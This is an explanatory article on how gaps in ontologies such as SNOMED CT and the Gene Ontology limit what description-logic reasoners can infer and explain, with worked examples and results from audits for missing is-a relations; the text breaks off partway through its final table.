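# Incomplete ontologies and explainable AI: how missing concepts and relations limit symbolic reasoning

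## What an ontology is and how a reasoner explains an answer

In computer science, an ontology is a set of logical statements about the concepts of a field and the relations between them, written in a form that a program can process. A medical ontology may contain statements such as "endocarditis is an inflammation" and "a heart valve is part of the heart". A program called a reasoner derives further statements from these, and for each one it can return the statements it used. Researchers in explainable AI, a field which tries to give people understandable reasons for a computer's decisions, value ontologies for this ability. But large ontologies lack many concepts and relations that experts would accept, and a reasoner cannot use a missing statement or cite it in an explanation.

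### Concepts, roles and axioms

*On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) illustrates the parts of an ontology with a university. Person, Researcher and Professor are concepts, or classes of things. SupervisedBy is a role, a named relation between two things. Bob and Mike are individuals, particular people who belong to one or more of the classes. Each statement is an axiom, whether it is about concepts, such as "Every researcher is a person with a PhD title", or about an individual, such as "Bob is a researcher".

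Programs can reason reliably with an axiom only if it has an exact meaning. Early systems such as semantic networks, which stored knowledge as labelled arrows between words, did not give their statements exact meanings (Suntisrivaraporn, 2009, *Polynomial-Time Reasoning Support for Design and Maintenance of Large-Scale Biomedical Ontologies*). An arrow labelled "has-color" from Frog to Green could mean that frogs are only ever green, that every frog has at least some green on it, or that frogs are green unless a later statement overrides this. Two programs could therefore draw different conclusions from the same network. Attempts to remove this ambiguity led to description logics, a family of formal languages in which every expression has one mathematical meaning. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), the standard language for ontologies on the web, is based on these logics.

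One of the lightest of them is EL. Developers of SNOMED CT, a very large ontology of clinical terms, use a variant of it. EL has few ways to build a concept. The starting points are concept names, such as Arthritis, and the top concept ⊤, which covers everything. The sign ⊓ means "and". The expression ∃r.C means "has some": it covers everything that stands in the relation r to at least one C. With these pieces Suntisrivaraporn builds the concept of a bacterial ulcer of the mouth:

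Ulcer ⊓ ∃has-location.Mouth ⊓ ∃caused-by.Bacterium

EL has no "not", no "or" and no "only", which keeps reasoning fast. Koopmann notes in *Explaining Reasoning Results for Description Logic Ontologies* that the time a reasoner needs for EL grows no faster than a fixed power of the ontology's size, whereas adding "not" or "or" makes the worst case exponential.

For concepts C and D, the axiom C ⊑ D means that every C is a D, which is the is-a relation. The axiom C ≡ D means that C and D cover exactly the same things, so it is equivalent to C ⊑ D and D ⊑ C together.

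### A small ontology with a missing axiom

The following invented ontology has four axioms, few enough to check by hand.

| Label | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ Osteoarthritis | Every case of knee osteoarthritis is a case of osteoarthritis. |
| K2 | KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ ∃site.KneeJoint | Every case of knee osteoarthritis has some knee joint as its site. |
| K3 | KneeArthritis ≡ Arthritis ⊓ ∃site.KneeJoint | Knee arthritis is exactly arthritis that has some knee joint as its site. |
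| K4 | Arthritis ⊑ JointDisease | Every case of arthritis is a case of joint disease. |

Osteoarthritis is a common form of arthritis, and any doctor would accept the axiom Osteoarthritis ⊑ Arthritis, but the ontology lacks it. We call this missing axiom M.

Under K2, every case of knee osteoarthritis has a knee joint as its site, but a disease can have that site without being osteoarthritis. K3 holds in both directions, so anything that is arthritis and has a knee joint as its site must be knee arthritis. A reasoner can therefore use K3 to recognise a case of knee arthritis from these features.

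What follows from the four axioms is defined using interpretations, each of which describes a possible situation in terms of sets. An interpretation has a domain, which is a collection of things, and an assignment, which gives each concept name a set of those things and each role name a set of pairs of them. These determine the sets for larger concepts. The set for C ⊓ D contains whatever lies in the sets for both C and D, and the set for ∃r.C contains each thing that r pairs with at least one member of C. An interpretation satisfies C ⊑ D if the set for C lies inside the set for D, and C ≡ D if the two sets are equal. A model of the ontology is an interpretation that satisfies all its axioms. The ontology entails an axiom if that axiom holds in every model.

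KneeArthritis ⊑ JointDisease passes this test. In any model, every member of KneeArthritis is a member of Arthritis by K3, and every member of Arthritis is a member of JointDisease by K4. Every member of KneeArthritis is therefore a member of JointDisease, so the axiom holds in every model.

KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis does not follow from K1–K4, as a single model shows. Its domain contains two things, d and k. Only d belongs to Osteoarthritis and KneeOsteoarthritis, only k belongs to KneeJoint, and the only pair in site is (d, k). Arthritis, KneeArthritis and JointDisease are empty. K1 and K2 hold because d is a case of osteoarthritis with a knee joint as its site. K3 holds because both its sides are empty, and K4 holds because the empty set is a subset of every set. Yet d is a case of knee osteoarthritis and not of knee arthritis. This is medically impossible, but only M would rule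 it out.

Once M is in the ontology, the conclusion follows in three steps:

1. K1 and M give KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ Arthritis.
2. Step 1 and K2 give KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ Arthritis ⊓ ∃site.KneeJoint.
3. Step 2 and K3, from right to left, give KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis.

### Open and closed worlds

Without M, the four axioms neither entail nor rule out that knee osteoarthritis is a kind of knee arthritis. If d also belongs to Arthritis, KneeArthritis and JointDisease in the model above, all four axioms still hold, and so does the is-a relation. The relation is therefore unknown rather than false under the open-world assumption, which does not treat a statement as false merely because the ontology neither contains nor entails it.

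Most databases, by contrast, use a closed-world reading, which treats anything not listed as false. If an airline's table of flights has no row for a Tuesday flight from Oslo to Lima, the booking system answers that there is no such flight. This suits a table whose owner undertakes to list everything, but the people who build a medical ontology make no such commitment. A closed-world reading of K1 to K4 would produce the false answer "no, knee osteoarthritis is not a kind of knee arthritis", while the open-world reading produces no answer. A user who takes the link's absence from the reasoner's output for a "no" has applied the closed-world reading to an ontology.

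New information also affects the two readings differently. A new row in the flight table can turn an earlier "no" into a "yes", but a new axiom in an ontology can only remove models. Whatever held in all the old models therefore holds in all the remaining ones, so adding M brings new conclusions without cancelling any earlier ones.

### Justifications and proofs

An ontology may contain hundreds of thousands of axioms, but a given conclusion follows from only a handful of them. A justification for an entailment is a set of the ontology's axioms that is sufficient for the entailment, but would not be if any axiom were removed. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008) call this a minimal axiom set in *Debugging SNOMED CT Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*.

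The simplest way to compute one is to delete axioms one at a time. After each deletion the reasoner checks whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the axiom stays out, and if it does not, the axiom goes back in. For KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis, with M now in the ontology, the procedure runs like this:

| Axiom deleted | Does the conclusion still follow? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | No: nothing connects knee osteoarthritis to osteoarthritis, so M does not apply to it. | K1 goes back in. |
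| K2 | No: nothing connects knee osteoarthritis to a knee joint. | K2 goes back in. |
| K3 | No: no axiom gives a sufficient condition for knee arthritis. | K3 goes back in. |
| K4 | Yes: the three steps never used it. | K4 stays out. |
| M | No: nothing connects osteoarthritis to arthritis. | M goes back in. |

The justification is {K1, K2, K3, M}. The axiom that the original ontology lacked is now part of the explanation.

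A conclusion can have more than one justification. In a small medical ontology of Suntisrivaraporn's, endocarditis is inferred to be a heart disease by two routes, because the tissue it affects, the endocardium, is part of both the heart valve and the heart wall. Each route uses its own set of six axioms, and the sets differ in one axiom. Removing the conclusion requires breaking both justifications. The number of justifications can also grow very quickly. Koopmann constructs a family of EL ontologies in which 30 axioms yield 1,024 justifications for one conclusion. Conclusions in real ontologies usually have far fewer. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn found that 68% of 27,477 is-a relations that follow from SNOMED CT had a single justification. The justifications they computed had seven axioms on average, and 78% had ten or fewer.

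A justification identifies the axioms behind a conclusion, and a proof shows how they combine. A proof starts from axioms in the ontology and reaches the conclusion through intermediate statements, each of which follows from earlier ones. The three steps above are a proof. Four axioms hardly need one, but a reader may not see how a dozen axioms full of nested "has some" expressions fit together. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020) warn in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* that a proof can also be hard to follow, either because it is very long or because its individual steps are difficult for someone without training in logic. Length seems to be the smaller problem for EL. Koopmann reports that proofs from ELK, a widely used reasoner for logics of this family, rarely exceed 20 steps on a large collection of OWL ontologies. Protégé, a popular ontology editor, displays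 justifications as a standard feature and proofs through a plug-in. Both kinds of explanation exist only for conclusions that follow from the ontology, so explaining a missing conclusion requires other methods.

### How a finger amputation became a hand amputation

The standard example of using a justification comes from SNOMED CT. An older version entailed that "amputation of finger" is a kind of "amputation of hand", so a search for patients who had lost a hand would also have returned patients who had lost a finger. Koopmann describes finding the responsible axioms among around 300,000, though the January 2005 release that Baader and Suntisrivaraporn searched had 379,704.

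The cause lay in how SNOMED CT represents the body. SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model* distinguishes three concepts for each organ or body part. The "entire" concept covers only whole organs, the "part" concept covers their proper parts, and the "structure" concept covers both. "Liver structure", for instance, means some or all of the liver. The arrangement is useful because a liver disease need not affect the whole liver, and a doctor who looks for liver diseases wants the partial ones too. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn reproduce the error in a toy ontology of 12 axioms, and the justification consists of these four:

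- AmputationOfFinger ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerStructure
- AmputationOfHand ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandStructure
- FingerStructure ⊑ HandPart
- HandPart ⊑ HandStructure ⊓ ∃part.HandEntire

A finger structure is a hand part, and a hand part is a hand structure. An amputation with a finger structure as its site therefore has a hand structure as its site, so by the second axiom it is an amputation of the hand. None of the four axioms looks wrong at a glance, and the same pattern gives a correct result for injuries, since an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. The false conclusion arises because "amputation of hand" means the loss of the whole hand, but its definition also covers the loss of any part of it. Using "entire" concepts in the first two axioms would prevent this.

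The actual SNOMED CT axioms are less tidy. Suntisrivaraporn prints the only justification, which has six axioms. One places "amputation of finger" under "amputation of finger without thumb", and another makes a procedure's direct site a special case of its site. The other four define the two amputations and link finger structures to hand structures, much as in the toy version.

A search for those six axioms that deleted one axiom at a time had not finished after 24 hours. A faster method, which repeatedly splits the ontology in half and discards one half whenever the other is enough for the conclusion, took 26 minutes. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn then cut the ontology down before searching. They started with a set containing only the name "amputation of finger". Whenever the set contained every name on an axiom's left-hand side, they collected the axiom and added the names on its right-hand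 side to the set, until there was nothing new to add. They proved that such a collection contains every justification for every is-a relation of the starting concept. For "amputation of finger" it had 57 axioms, and searching them took half a second.

Not every copy of SNOMED CT defines the concept this way. ART-DECOR's *Amputation of hand*, an online copy of the entry, also gives the site as "hand structure" but marks the concept as "primitive", so its axiom uses ⊑, like K2, rather than ≡, like K3. A reasoner therefore cannot infer from a procedure's site that it is a hand amputation, which blocks the error in the form described above. However, the reasoner also cannot recognise a genuine hand amputation by its features. Finger amputation is not among the concepts directly below the entry, though it could still be further down.

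### The claim that errors can be traced

Cases like this one support the general claim that the conclusions of symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules and statements, can be explained. Koopmann argues that if a symbolic system reaches a false conclusion and the reasoning program has no bug, "this can only be due to an error in the knowledge base", which people can find and repair. In his view, systems that learn from data cannot match this transparency and control. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) makes the milder claim that conclusions of knowledge-based systems can "generally be explained". Alrabbaa and colleagues hold that decisions from symbolic reasoning are "in principle easy to explain", but that in practice things are "not so rosy".

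The strong version follows from the definition of entailment. If every axiom in a justification is true of the real world, then the real world is one of the situations that satisfy them, so whatever they entail is also true of it. A false conclusion therefore means that each of its justifications contains at least one false axiom. In the amputation case, this narrowed the search from 379,704 axioms to six, but someone who knew what surgeons mean by "amputation of hand" still had to identify which was false.

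Much current work joins a neural network, which learns from data, to a symbolic reasoner, and the claim holds there in a weaker form. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes such systems as typically "interpretable by design", provided that the symbolic reasoning stays within complexity limits and that the neural and symbolic parts use their symbols with the same meaning. A user can then trace which symbols led to a prediction and correct the wrong ones. The trace is faithful to the symbolic computation, but it does not by itself explain how the neural network produced those symbols. If a network had proposed M, a reasoner could display the axiom in its justification and show exactly what depends on it, but the justification would not include the grounds for M itself.

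Koopmann's guarantee also concerns only conclusions that the reasoner draws. K1 to K4 are all true, and so is everything they entail. But a doctor who queries the original ontology for cases of knee arthritis will still miss patients with knee osteoarthritis, and a search for a faulty axiom would find none.

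## What counts as a gap in an ontology

A gap is a concept, axiom or fact that belongs to the domain an ontology covers but that the ontology neither states nor entails. The missing axiom M is an example. An ontology with at least one gap is incomplete.

By this definition, K1 to K4 have several gaps, including M, KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis and Osteoarthritis ⊑ JointDisease. Adding M fills them all. Adding only KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis would satisfy a doctor who searches for knee arthritis, but osteoarthritis of any other joint would still not count as arthritis. Repairing only the gap a user noticed may therefore leave the underlying gap open.

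### Kinds of gap

Gaps differ in what is missing, as variations on the knee ontology show.

| What is missing | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A concept | K1 to K4 have no name for the hip joint. | Nobody can write an axiom about hip disease until someone adds the name. |
| An is-a relation | M | The reasoner does not place osteoarthritis under arthritis. |
| A role statement | Someone leaves out K2. | Nothing connects knee osteoarthritis to the knee joint. |
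| A definition | K3 has ⊑ in place of ≡. | The reasoner cannot recognise a case of knee arthritis by its features. |
| A disjointness axiom | No axiom rules out a joint that is both a knee joint and a hip joint. | The reasoner does not object to such a joint. |
| A fact about an individual | The ontology lists one patient's disease, but not that it is knee osteoarthritis. | A query for knee osteoarthritis does not return this case. |

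A disjointness axiom has the form KneeJoint ⊓ HipJoint ⊑ ⊥, where ⊥ is the concept that has no instances. Basic EL does not include ⊥, though some of its extensions do.

A missing definition tends to produce missing is-a relations. SNOMED International's *rheumatoid arthritis* explains that this disease is still a primitive concept in SNOMED CT, meaning that it has only necessary conditions. Editors must therefore add it by hand as the parent of every subtype, such as rheumatoid arthritis of the sacroiliac joint, and a reasoner cannot infer any link they omit. But a primitive concept is not always a gap, because for some diseases no combination of features that the language can express picks out exactly the right cases.

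### Entailed, contradicted or undetermined

A reasoner can determine whether an ontology entails a proposed axiom, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (Mashkova and Hoehndorf, 2026) gives the conditions for a consistent ontology, which is one that has at least one model. An axiom is entailed if it holds in every model of the ontology, contradicted if it holds in none, and undetermined if it holds in some models and fails in others. Exactly one of these conditions applies to each proposed axiom.

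M is undetermined relative to K1 to K4, because it is false in the earlier model with two elements, d and k, and true in the variant where d is also a case of arthritis.

The absurd candidate KneeJoint ⊑ Arthritis, "every knee joint is a case of arthritis", is also undetermined. It fails in both of those models, because k is a knee joint but not a case of arthritis. It holds in a model that contains a single thing, which belongs to every named concept and stands in every role to itself. That thing also belongs to every concept that EL can express, so every EL axiom holds in this model. An ontology written purely in EL is therefore consistent with every EL axiom.

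Even a disjointness axiom is not always enough to rule out an absurd candidate. Suppose we add the axiom that nothing is both a knee joint and a joint disease. Together with K4, the candidate then implies that there are no knee joints, which is strange but consistent. The ontology contradicts the candidate only when it also records that some particular thing is a knee joint.

If all the axioms of an ontology are true, then any true axiom it does not entail is undetermined. Such an axiom holds in the domain itself, which is a model of the ontology, but fails in some other model because it is not entailed. An undetermined axiom need not be true, however, as in the knee joint example. A reasoner can list the undetermined candidates but cannot tell which are true.

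### Complete relative to what?

An ontology alone cannot determine whether an undetermined axiom is true. In theory, the axiom is true if it holds in the intended interpretation, the one that matches the domain as it really is. Nobody can inspect that interpretation directly, so in practice an expert decides. Lambrix (2019), in *Completing and Debugging Ontologies*, models the expert as an oracle, a function that takes an axiom and returns true or false. He notes that methods for detecting missing axioms usually miss some gaps and yield only candidates, which an expert must confirm. Most of the work he surveys assumes that the oracle is always right.

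A more modest standard requires the ontology only to answer a given list of questions. K1 to K4 are complete for the question "Which joint does knee osteoarthritis affect?" but incomplete for "Is knee osteoarthritis a kind of knee arthritis?" The list depends on what the ontology is for. Alomair (2025), in *Formal Approach to Information Uncertainty Modelling and Domain Adequacy in DIS Ontologies*, likewise judges an ontology's adequacy by whether it captures the concepts, relations and instances that its intended scope and purpose require.

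### Questioning an expert until nothing is open

*Completing Description Logic Knowledge Bases using Formal Concept Analysis* (Baader, Ganter and colleagues, 2007) describes a procedure by which an expert and a reasoner together can make an ontology complete for a finite list of interesting concepts. The procedure considers claims about these concepts of the form "whatever belongs to all of these concepts also belongs to all of those". The ontology is complete for the list if every such claim that is true in the intended interpretation follows from the axioms, and every false one has a counterexample among the recorded individuals.

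The program goes through the left-hand sides of these claims in a fixed order, starting with the empty one, which applies to every individual. For each, it forms the strongest claim that no recorded individual refutes. If the reasoner can derive the claim, the program moves on. Otherwise, the expert decides whether the claim is true. If it is, the program adds it as an axiom. If not, the expert must supply a counterexample, and the program tries a weaker claim. The program skips any left-hand side that the accepted claims make redundant.

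With K1 to K4 and the list JointDisease, Arthritis, Osteoarthritis, the expert gets four questions:

| Question | Answer | Addition to the ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Is everything a joint disease, an arthritis and an osteoarthritis? | No | A knee joint, which is none of these |
| Is every osteoarthritis an arthritis and a joint disease? | Yes | Osteoarthritis ⊑ Arthritis ⊓ JointDisease |
| Is every arthritis a joint disease and an osteoarthritis? | No | A case of gout, which is an arthritis but not an osteoarthritis |
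| Is every joint disease an arthritis? | No | A case of bleeding into a joint, which is a joint disease but not an arthritis |

The first question is absurd because the ontology contains no individuals yet that could rule the claim out. The second question reveals M. After the third question, the strongest remaining claim about arthritis is that every arthritis is a joint disease. The reasoner derives this from K4, so the expert is never asked about it. Three concepts allow 64 claims, many trivial, and the four answers settle all of them.

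Baader and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that the resulting ontology is complete for the list. They also show that it requires the fewest possible "yes" answers from the expert. The number of "no" answers depends on which counterexamples the expert chooses.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The existing axioms must all be true, because the procedure adds statements and never removes any. The logic must include "not", which EL lacks, because a counterexample is recorded as falling outside some concept. The expert must answer every question correctly, which may take a literature search or a new experiment. In the developers' first tests, on an ontology of human protein phosphatases (a family of enzymes), biologists sometimes made mistakes. *Usability Issues in Description Logic Knowledge Base Completion*, by Baader and Sertkaya, later extended the procedure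 to deal with problems from these tests.

The work can also grow exponentially with the number of concepts on the list, so nobody could run the procedure on all of SNOMED CT at once. The result is complete only for that list, so hip osteoarthritis stays missing if nobody thought to include it. The list may contain compound concepts such as ∃site.KneeJoint, but there are infinitely many of these, and the procedure might never end on an infinite list.

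### Problems that resemble gaps

Unlike a gap, an error makes the ontology entail something false, as when SNOMED CT placed finger amputations under hand amputations. Lambrix classes both as modelling defects because finding either one requires knowledge of the domain, whereas a reasoner can detect semantic defects, such as contradictions, by itself. Adding true axioms can fill a gap but can't remove an error, because new axioms never cancel old conclusions.

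Sometimes the ontology is sufficient but the reasoning program is incomplete, meaning that it doesn't find everything the ontology entails. If M is in the ontology but a program applies K3 only from left to right, the program will miss the entailed conclusion that knee osteoarthritis is a kind of knee arthritis. A complete program would find it, but no program could if M were missing from the ontology.

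Gödel's incompleteness theorem concerns a different kind of incompleteness. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory that covers basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. Adding such a statement as an axiom does not make the theory complete, because the larger theory has the same problem with other statements. K1 to K4 cannot express arithmetic, and a reasoner for EL can always work out whether an axiom follows. They leave the question about knee osteoarthritis open because nobody wrote down M, and adding that one axiom settles it.

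Ontology editors sometimes leave concepts out on purpose. SNOMED CT's editors withdrew the concept "pregnant woman" because it did not conform to their policy, and directed users to the finding "pregnancy" instead, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT November 2024 International Edition* (2024). SNOMED International's *2025 Early Visibility Release Notifications* (2025) also lists 371 concepts for withdrawal that refer to a "complication" without specifying its nature. The editors had already withdrawn the general concept "complication" because they lacked a consistent account of what belonged under it. These absences are not gaps relative to the editors' own aims, but a hospital that needs to record an unspecified complication may disagree, because it needs the ontology to answer different questions.

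### Is osteoarthritis a kind of arthritis?

M itself is a disputed case. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists "osteoarthritis of knee is-a arthritis of knee" among 407 relations missing from the September 2023 US edition of SNOMED CT. Without that relation, a search for knee arthritis missed most of the relevant patients. The 407 relations came from earlier audits. In those audits, programs proposed candidates, largely from patterns in the concepts' names and in the hierarchy, and one or two experts (physicians and terminology specialists from the US National Library of Medicine) judged a random sample. Where there were two, both had to agree.

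But the absence of this relation follows from the way SNOMED CT defines the two diseases. In HL7's *Arthritis (disorder)* (2025), a copy of the entry on a server of a health-data standards body, arthritis has two defining features: its site is a joint, and its morphology, the kind of change in the tissue, is inflammatory. Leaving out some of the detail, the definition is:

Arthritis ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃morphology.Inflammation ⊓ ∃site.Joint

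Knee osteoarthritis had a different morphology. TermHub's *239873007 Osteoarthritis of knee*, which reproduces the entry as of July 2022, lists a degenerative abnormality in the knee joint but no inflammation, so a reasoner could not infer that it was a kind of arthritis. The text definition in TermHub's *371081002 Arthritis of knee*, meant for human readers, is less strict. It attributes the inflammation to "wear and tear or degeneration of the knee's cartilage", which is close to a description of osteoarthritis.

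The editors knew about the omission. In SNOMED International's *2021-10-19 Editorial Advisory Group Conference call* (2021), the minutes of a discussion about a related spinal disease, they note that osteoarthritis "is not modeled as an arthritis", but they treat this as a fact to work with and do not list it as a defect. HL7's copy shows a direct is-a relation from osteoarthritis to arthritis as inactive, so an older version contained the link. This does not prove that the editors rejected it, because the link from rheumatoid arthritis is also inactive, and a direct link becomes redundant when a more specific concept comes between the two.

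The editors then changed their account of osteoarthritis but kept inflammation as a defining feature of arthritis. The November 2024 release, published eight days before Hao and colleagues' paper, treats osteoarthritis as both degenerative and inflammatory. SNOMED International's *Osteoarthritis* (2025) explains that medical reference works no longer regard the disease as simple wear and tear, and so it "is now a subtype of arthritis". On the editors' present view, the axiom missing in 2023 was therefore a role statement, Osteoarthritis ⊑ ∃morphology.Inflammation, and the is-a relation that the audit reported was a consequence of it.

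Whether the 2023 edition had a gap here depends on the standard. It did according to the audit's experts and the editors' later view of the disease. But the editors at the time considered osteoarthritis degenerative and arthritis inflammatory, and by that view the omission was correct. The axioms left the disputed relation undetermined, because they gave knee osteoarthritis a degenerative morphology without ruling out an inflammatory one. A reasoner cannot distinguish an editor's decision to leave out a relation from an oversight. In this case, only the minutes of a conference call show which it was.

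The experts and the editors did not agree on every relation. The audit also counted "spondylosis is-a arthritis of spine" as missing. In 2021, the editors decided to model spondylosis, a spinal disease, as a degenerative disorder separate from osteoarthritis. When they revised osteoarthritis to be partly inflammatory in the November 2024 release, they described spondylosis as a more general degenerative process in the spine and did not mention inflammation.

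## Why large ontologies stay incomplete

In July 2025, the International Edition of SNOMED CT had 374,672 active concepts, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025). In principle, any of them could be a kind of any other, which gives about 140 billion possible is-a relations. Most are absurd, but a reasoner cannot rule them out. An expert who judged one relation per second without stopping would need more than 4,000 years, so editors can check only a small fraction of the relations that might be missing.

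### Limited expert time and a changing field

The field also changes while editors work. The US edition of SNOMED CT, which adds American content to the international one, had 358,356 concepts in September 2021 (Abeysinghe, Zheng and colleagues, *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations*, 2024). Four years later it had 382,170, a net gain of about 6,000 a year. The International Edition now appears monthly, and its November 2026 edition has a release date of 30 October (National Library of Medicine, *SNOMED CT International Edition*, 2026).

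Many additions fill known gaps. In November 2025, SNOMED International (2025) added 13 codes for tumour stages that had been missing from a standard cancer classification. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) describes about 400 new concepts for chromosome bands, the stripes geneticists use to locate genes. Editors will use these concepts to define disorders in which a piece of a chromosome is missing. The lack of these concepts had held up those definitions. The release notes also mention "known issues", faults that the editors understand and have agreed how to fix but have not fixed yet. The reasons range from a lack of time in the monthly cycle to the risk of destabilising the release.

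The Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, has been shrinking. It had 44,650 terms in November 2019 and 39,906 in July 2025. A release notice, Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026), gives 38,263 for June 2026. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that editors added 768 terms and removed 4,173 in under three years. Some of the removed terms described the results of experiments rather than the normal work of a gene. Others were redundant or combined facts that separate pathway models now express. The number of terms is therefore a poor measure of completeness.

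Over the same period, the number of statements linking a gene to one of these terms on experimental evidence rose from 996,903 to 1,135,364, and curators drew the new ones from roughly 15,000 papers. Yet the reviewed set for humans covers only 84% of protein-coding genes, and only 47% have a statement for each of the three things the ontology records: what the gene's product does, where in the cell it acts, and which larger process it contributes to. For bacteria, the average coverage is 49%. Editors cannot fill some of these gaps until someone does the necessary experiments.

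Revising the ontology also takes expert time. When the editors withdrew a group of terms for binding to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, curators had to review over 2,000 statements by hand. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* notes that new classes need manual analysis before they can be added to its models of how gene functions evolved.

### Names without definitions

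Editors often leave a concept primitive, without a full definition, and a reasoner then misses some of its subtypes. Abeysinghe and colleagues describe a case from the March 2020 US edition of SNOMED CT, in which "neoplasm of peripheral nerves of abdomen" (a tumour of those nerves) was primitive. "Malignant neoplasm of peripheral nerve of abdomen" had the same site and a narrower kind of tissue change, but the reasoner did not place it under the general concept. By March 2021 the editors had fully defined the general concept, and the reasoner derived the missing subtype relation.

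Primitive concepts, which lack full definitions, are common. *Detecting missing IS-A relations in the NCI Thesaurus* (Zheng, Abeysinghe and colleagues, 2020) reports that 11.6% of the 146,688 concepts in the thesaurus, the US National Cancer Institute's reference vocabulary for cancer research, were fully defined. The figure for the Gene Ontology was 26.9%. In the American extension of SNOMED CT, 57% of concepts (4,965 of 8,785) were primitive in September 2025, though the extension is only about 2% of the US edition.

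The evidence for SNOMED CT as a whole is older and indirect. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* (López-García and Schulz, 2016) cites a 2007 study in which 51% of concepts had the same description as their parent. The paper's own counts for January 2015 imply that at least 37% of concepts had is-a relations but no role statements.

### Many editors, many patterns

Two editors may describe similar concepts in different ways. To measure this, López-García and Schulz reduced each concept's description to a pattern, which records the roles the editor used and the part of SNOMED CT each role points to. The pattern for "fine needle biopsy of kidney", for example, is a procedure with a method, a body site and a device. They found 852 patterns, over 30% of which editors had used only once. In a sample of 50 one-off patterns, they found omissions, redundant statements and inconsistencies.

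Inconsistent patterns cause gaps because a reasoner compares what editors wrote. If one editor records the needle used in a biopsy and another leaves it out, a concept defined by the device used will include only the first biopsy. For example, the international editors record that an open fracture, in which the broken bone is exposed through a wound, is due to a traumatic event. In the American extension, 167 open-fracture concepts lacked this statement until editors added it for the September 2025 release. During the same work, they created left-sided or right-sided versions of disorders that had existed for only one side.

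### What the rules and the logic leave out

Editors sometimes know a fact that an ontology's modelling rules give them no way to state. In 2015, SNOMED CT's rules provided no roles for ten of its 18 main branches, including organisms and substances, which together held about 84,000 concepts. A reasoner had no features from which to infer is-a relations in those branches, so editors had to enter each link by hand or leave it to follow from other links. The rules change over time. One of the ten branches included measurable properties such as blood viscosity, and in July 2026 the editors added role statements to eight of these properties. The same release introduced three new roles for medical devices, one of which records an additive.

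The logic an ontology is written in also limits what it can express. In the NCI Thesaurus, "Lip and Oral Cavity Squamous Cell Carcinoma" covers cancers that arise in the lip or in the oral cavity. The description logic EL has no "or", so an editor working in EL would have to create a concept for "either site" and put both sites under it by hand.

Negation causes a similar problem. The NCI Thesaurus records that sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue or bone, "excludes" an origin in epithelial cells, which line the body's surfaces. A person reads "excludes" as a negation, but in the ontology's logic it is an ordinary relation. Unless another axiom gives the relation that meaning, a reasoner cannot conclude that a tumour of epithelial origin is not a sarcoma.

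### How an audit searches for gaps

Since nobody can check every pair, auditors use programs to pick out suspicious pairs. One method compares the words in concept names. Suppose an ontology already states that osteoarthritis is a kind of arthritis. The program replaces "osteoarthritis" in "knee osteoarthritis" with the more general "arthritis" and gets "knee arthritis". If a concept with that name exists and no is-a relation connects the two, the program proposes adding one. The method finds nothing with K1 to K4, because the replacement depends on the missing axiom M.

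Names can also be misleading. In the NCI Thesaurus, "Metastatic Malignant Neoplasm in the Pancreas" is a cancer that has spread to the pancreas from elsewhere, whereas "Metastatic Malignant Pancreatic Neoplasm" is one that began in the pancreas and has spread elsewhere. Despite their similar names, neither concept is a kind of the other.

Comparing definitions can catch such differences. For each statement in the possible parent's description, the program looks for one in the possible child's description that is the same or more specific. Suppose M is in the knee ontology but K3 has ⊑ in place of ≡, which makes knee arthritis primitive. Knee arthritis is described as arthritis with a site in the knee joint. Knee osteoarthritis matches both statements, so the program proposes the is-a relation that the reasoner can no longer derive. The proposal may be wrong, because a primitive concept's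 description may omit a feature that the child lacks. Abeysinghe and colleagues therefore require the names to fit as well.

Auditors can narrow the search further by looking for irregular regions in the hierarchy. In a regular hierarchy, two concepts that overlap have a single highest concept below both. In the NCI Thesaurus, "Skin Disorder" and "Non-Neoplastic Disorder By Site" had two: "Non-Neoplastic Skin Disorder" and "Cutaneous Pseudolymphoma", a benign skin condition that resembles a lymphoma. Researchers call this a non-lattice pair. Zheng and colleagues checked whether one of the lower concepts belonged under the other, as follows:

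1. They collected the words in the name of the pseudolymphoma and in the names of its ancestors. These included "non-neoplastic", "skin" and "disorder", which are all the words in the other concept's name.
2. They compared the main nouns in the same way, so that a word used only as a modifier would not count as a match.
3. They compared the role statements, of which the pseudolymphoma had 18 and the general disorder three, and found a match for each of the three.

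The program therefore proposed that cutaneous pseudolymphoma is a non-neoplastic skin disorder. With this relation in place, only one highest shared concept remains.

The same irregularity can also point to a missing concept. In SNOMED CT, "neoplasm of vulva" and "disorder of Bartholin's gland" had two highest shared subconcepts, a benign and a malignant tumour of that gland. Adding the concept "tumour of Bartholin's gland" above these two would make the region regular.

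### What the audits found

The table gives the results of five searches for missing is-a relations. The figures in the first row come from an audit by Bodenreider, as reported by Abeysinghe and colleagues. Bodenreider turned the words in each name into an artificial definition, then ran a reasoner on the definitions.

| Method | Ontology | Proposed | Judged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions built from names | SNOMED CT | 559 | 100 | 78 |
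| Replacing part of a name | SNOMED CT, March 2022 | 3,228 | 100 | 89 |
| Names and definitions in irregular regions | SNOMED CT, September 2021 | 982 | 150 | 118 |
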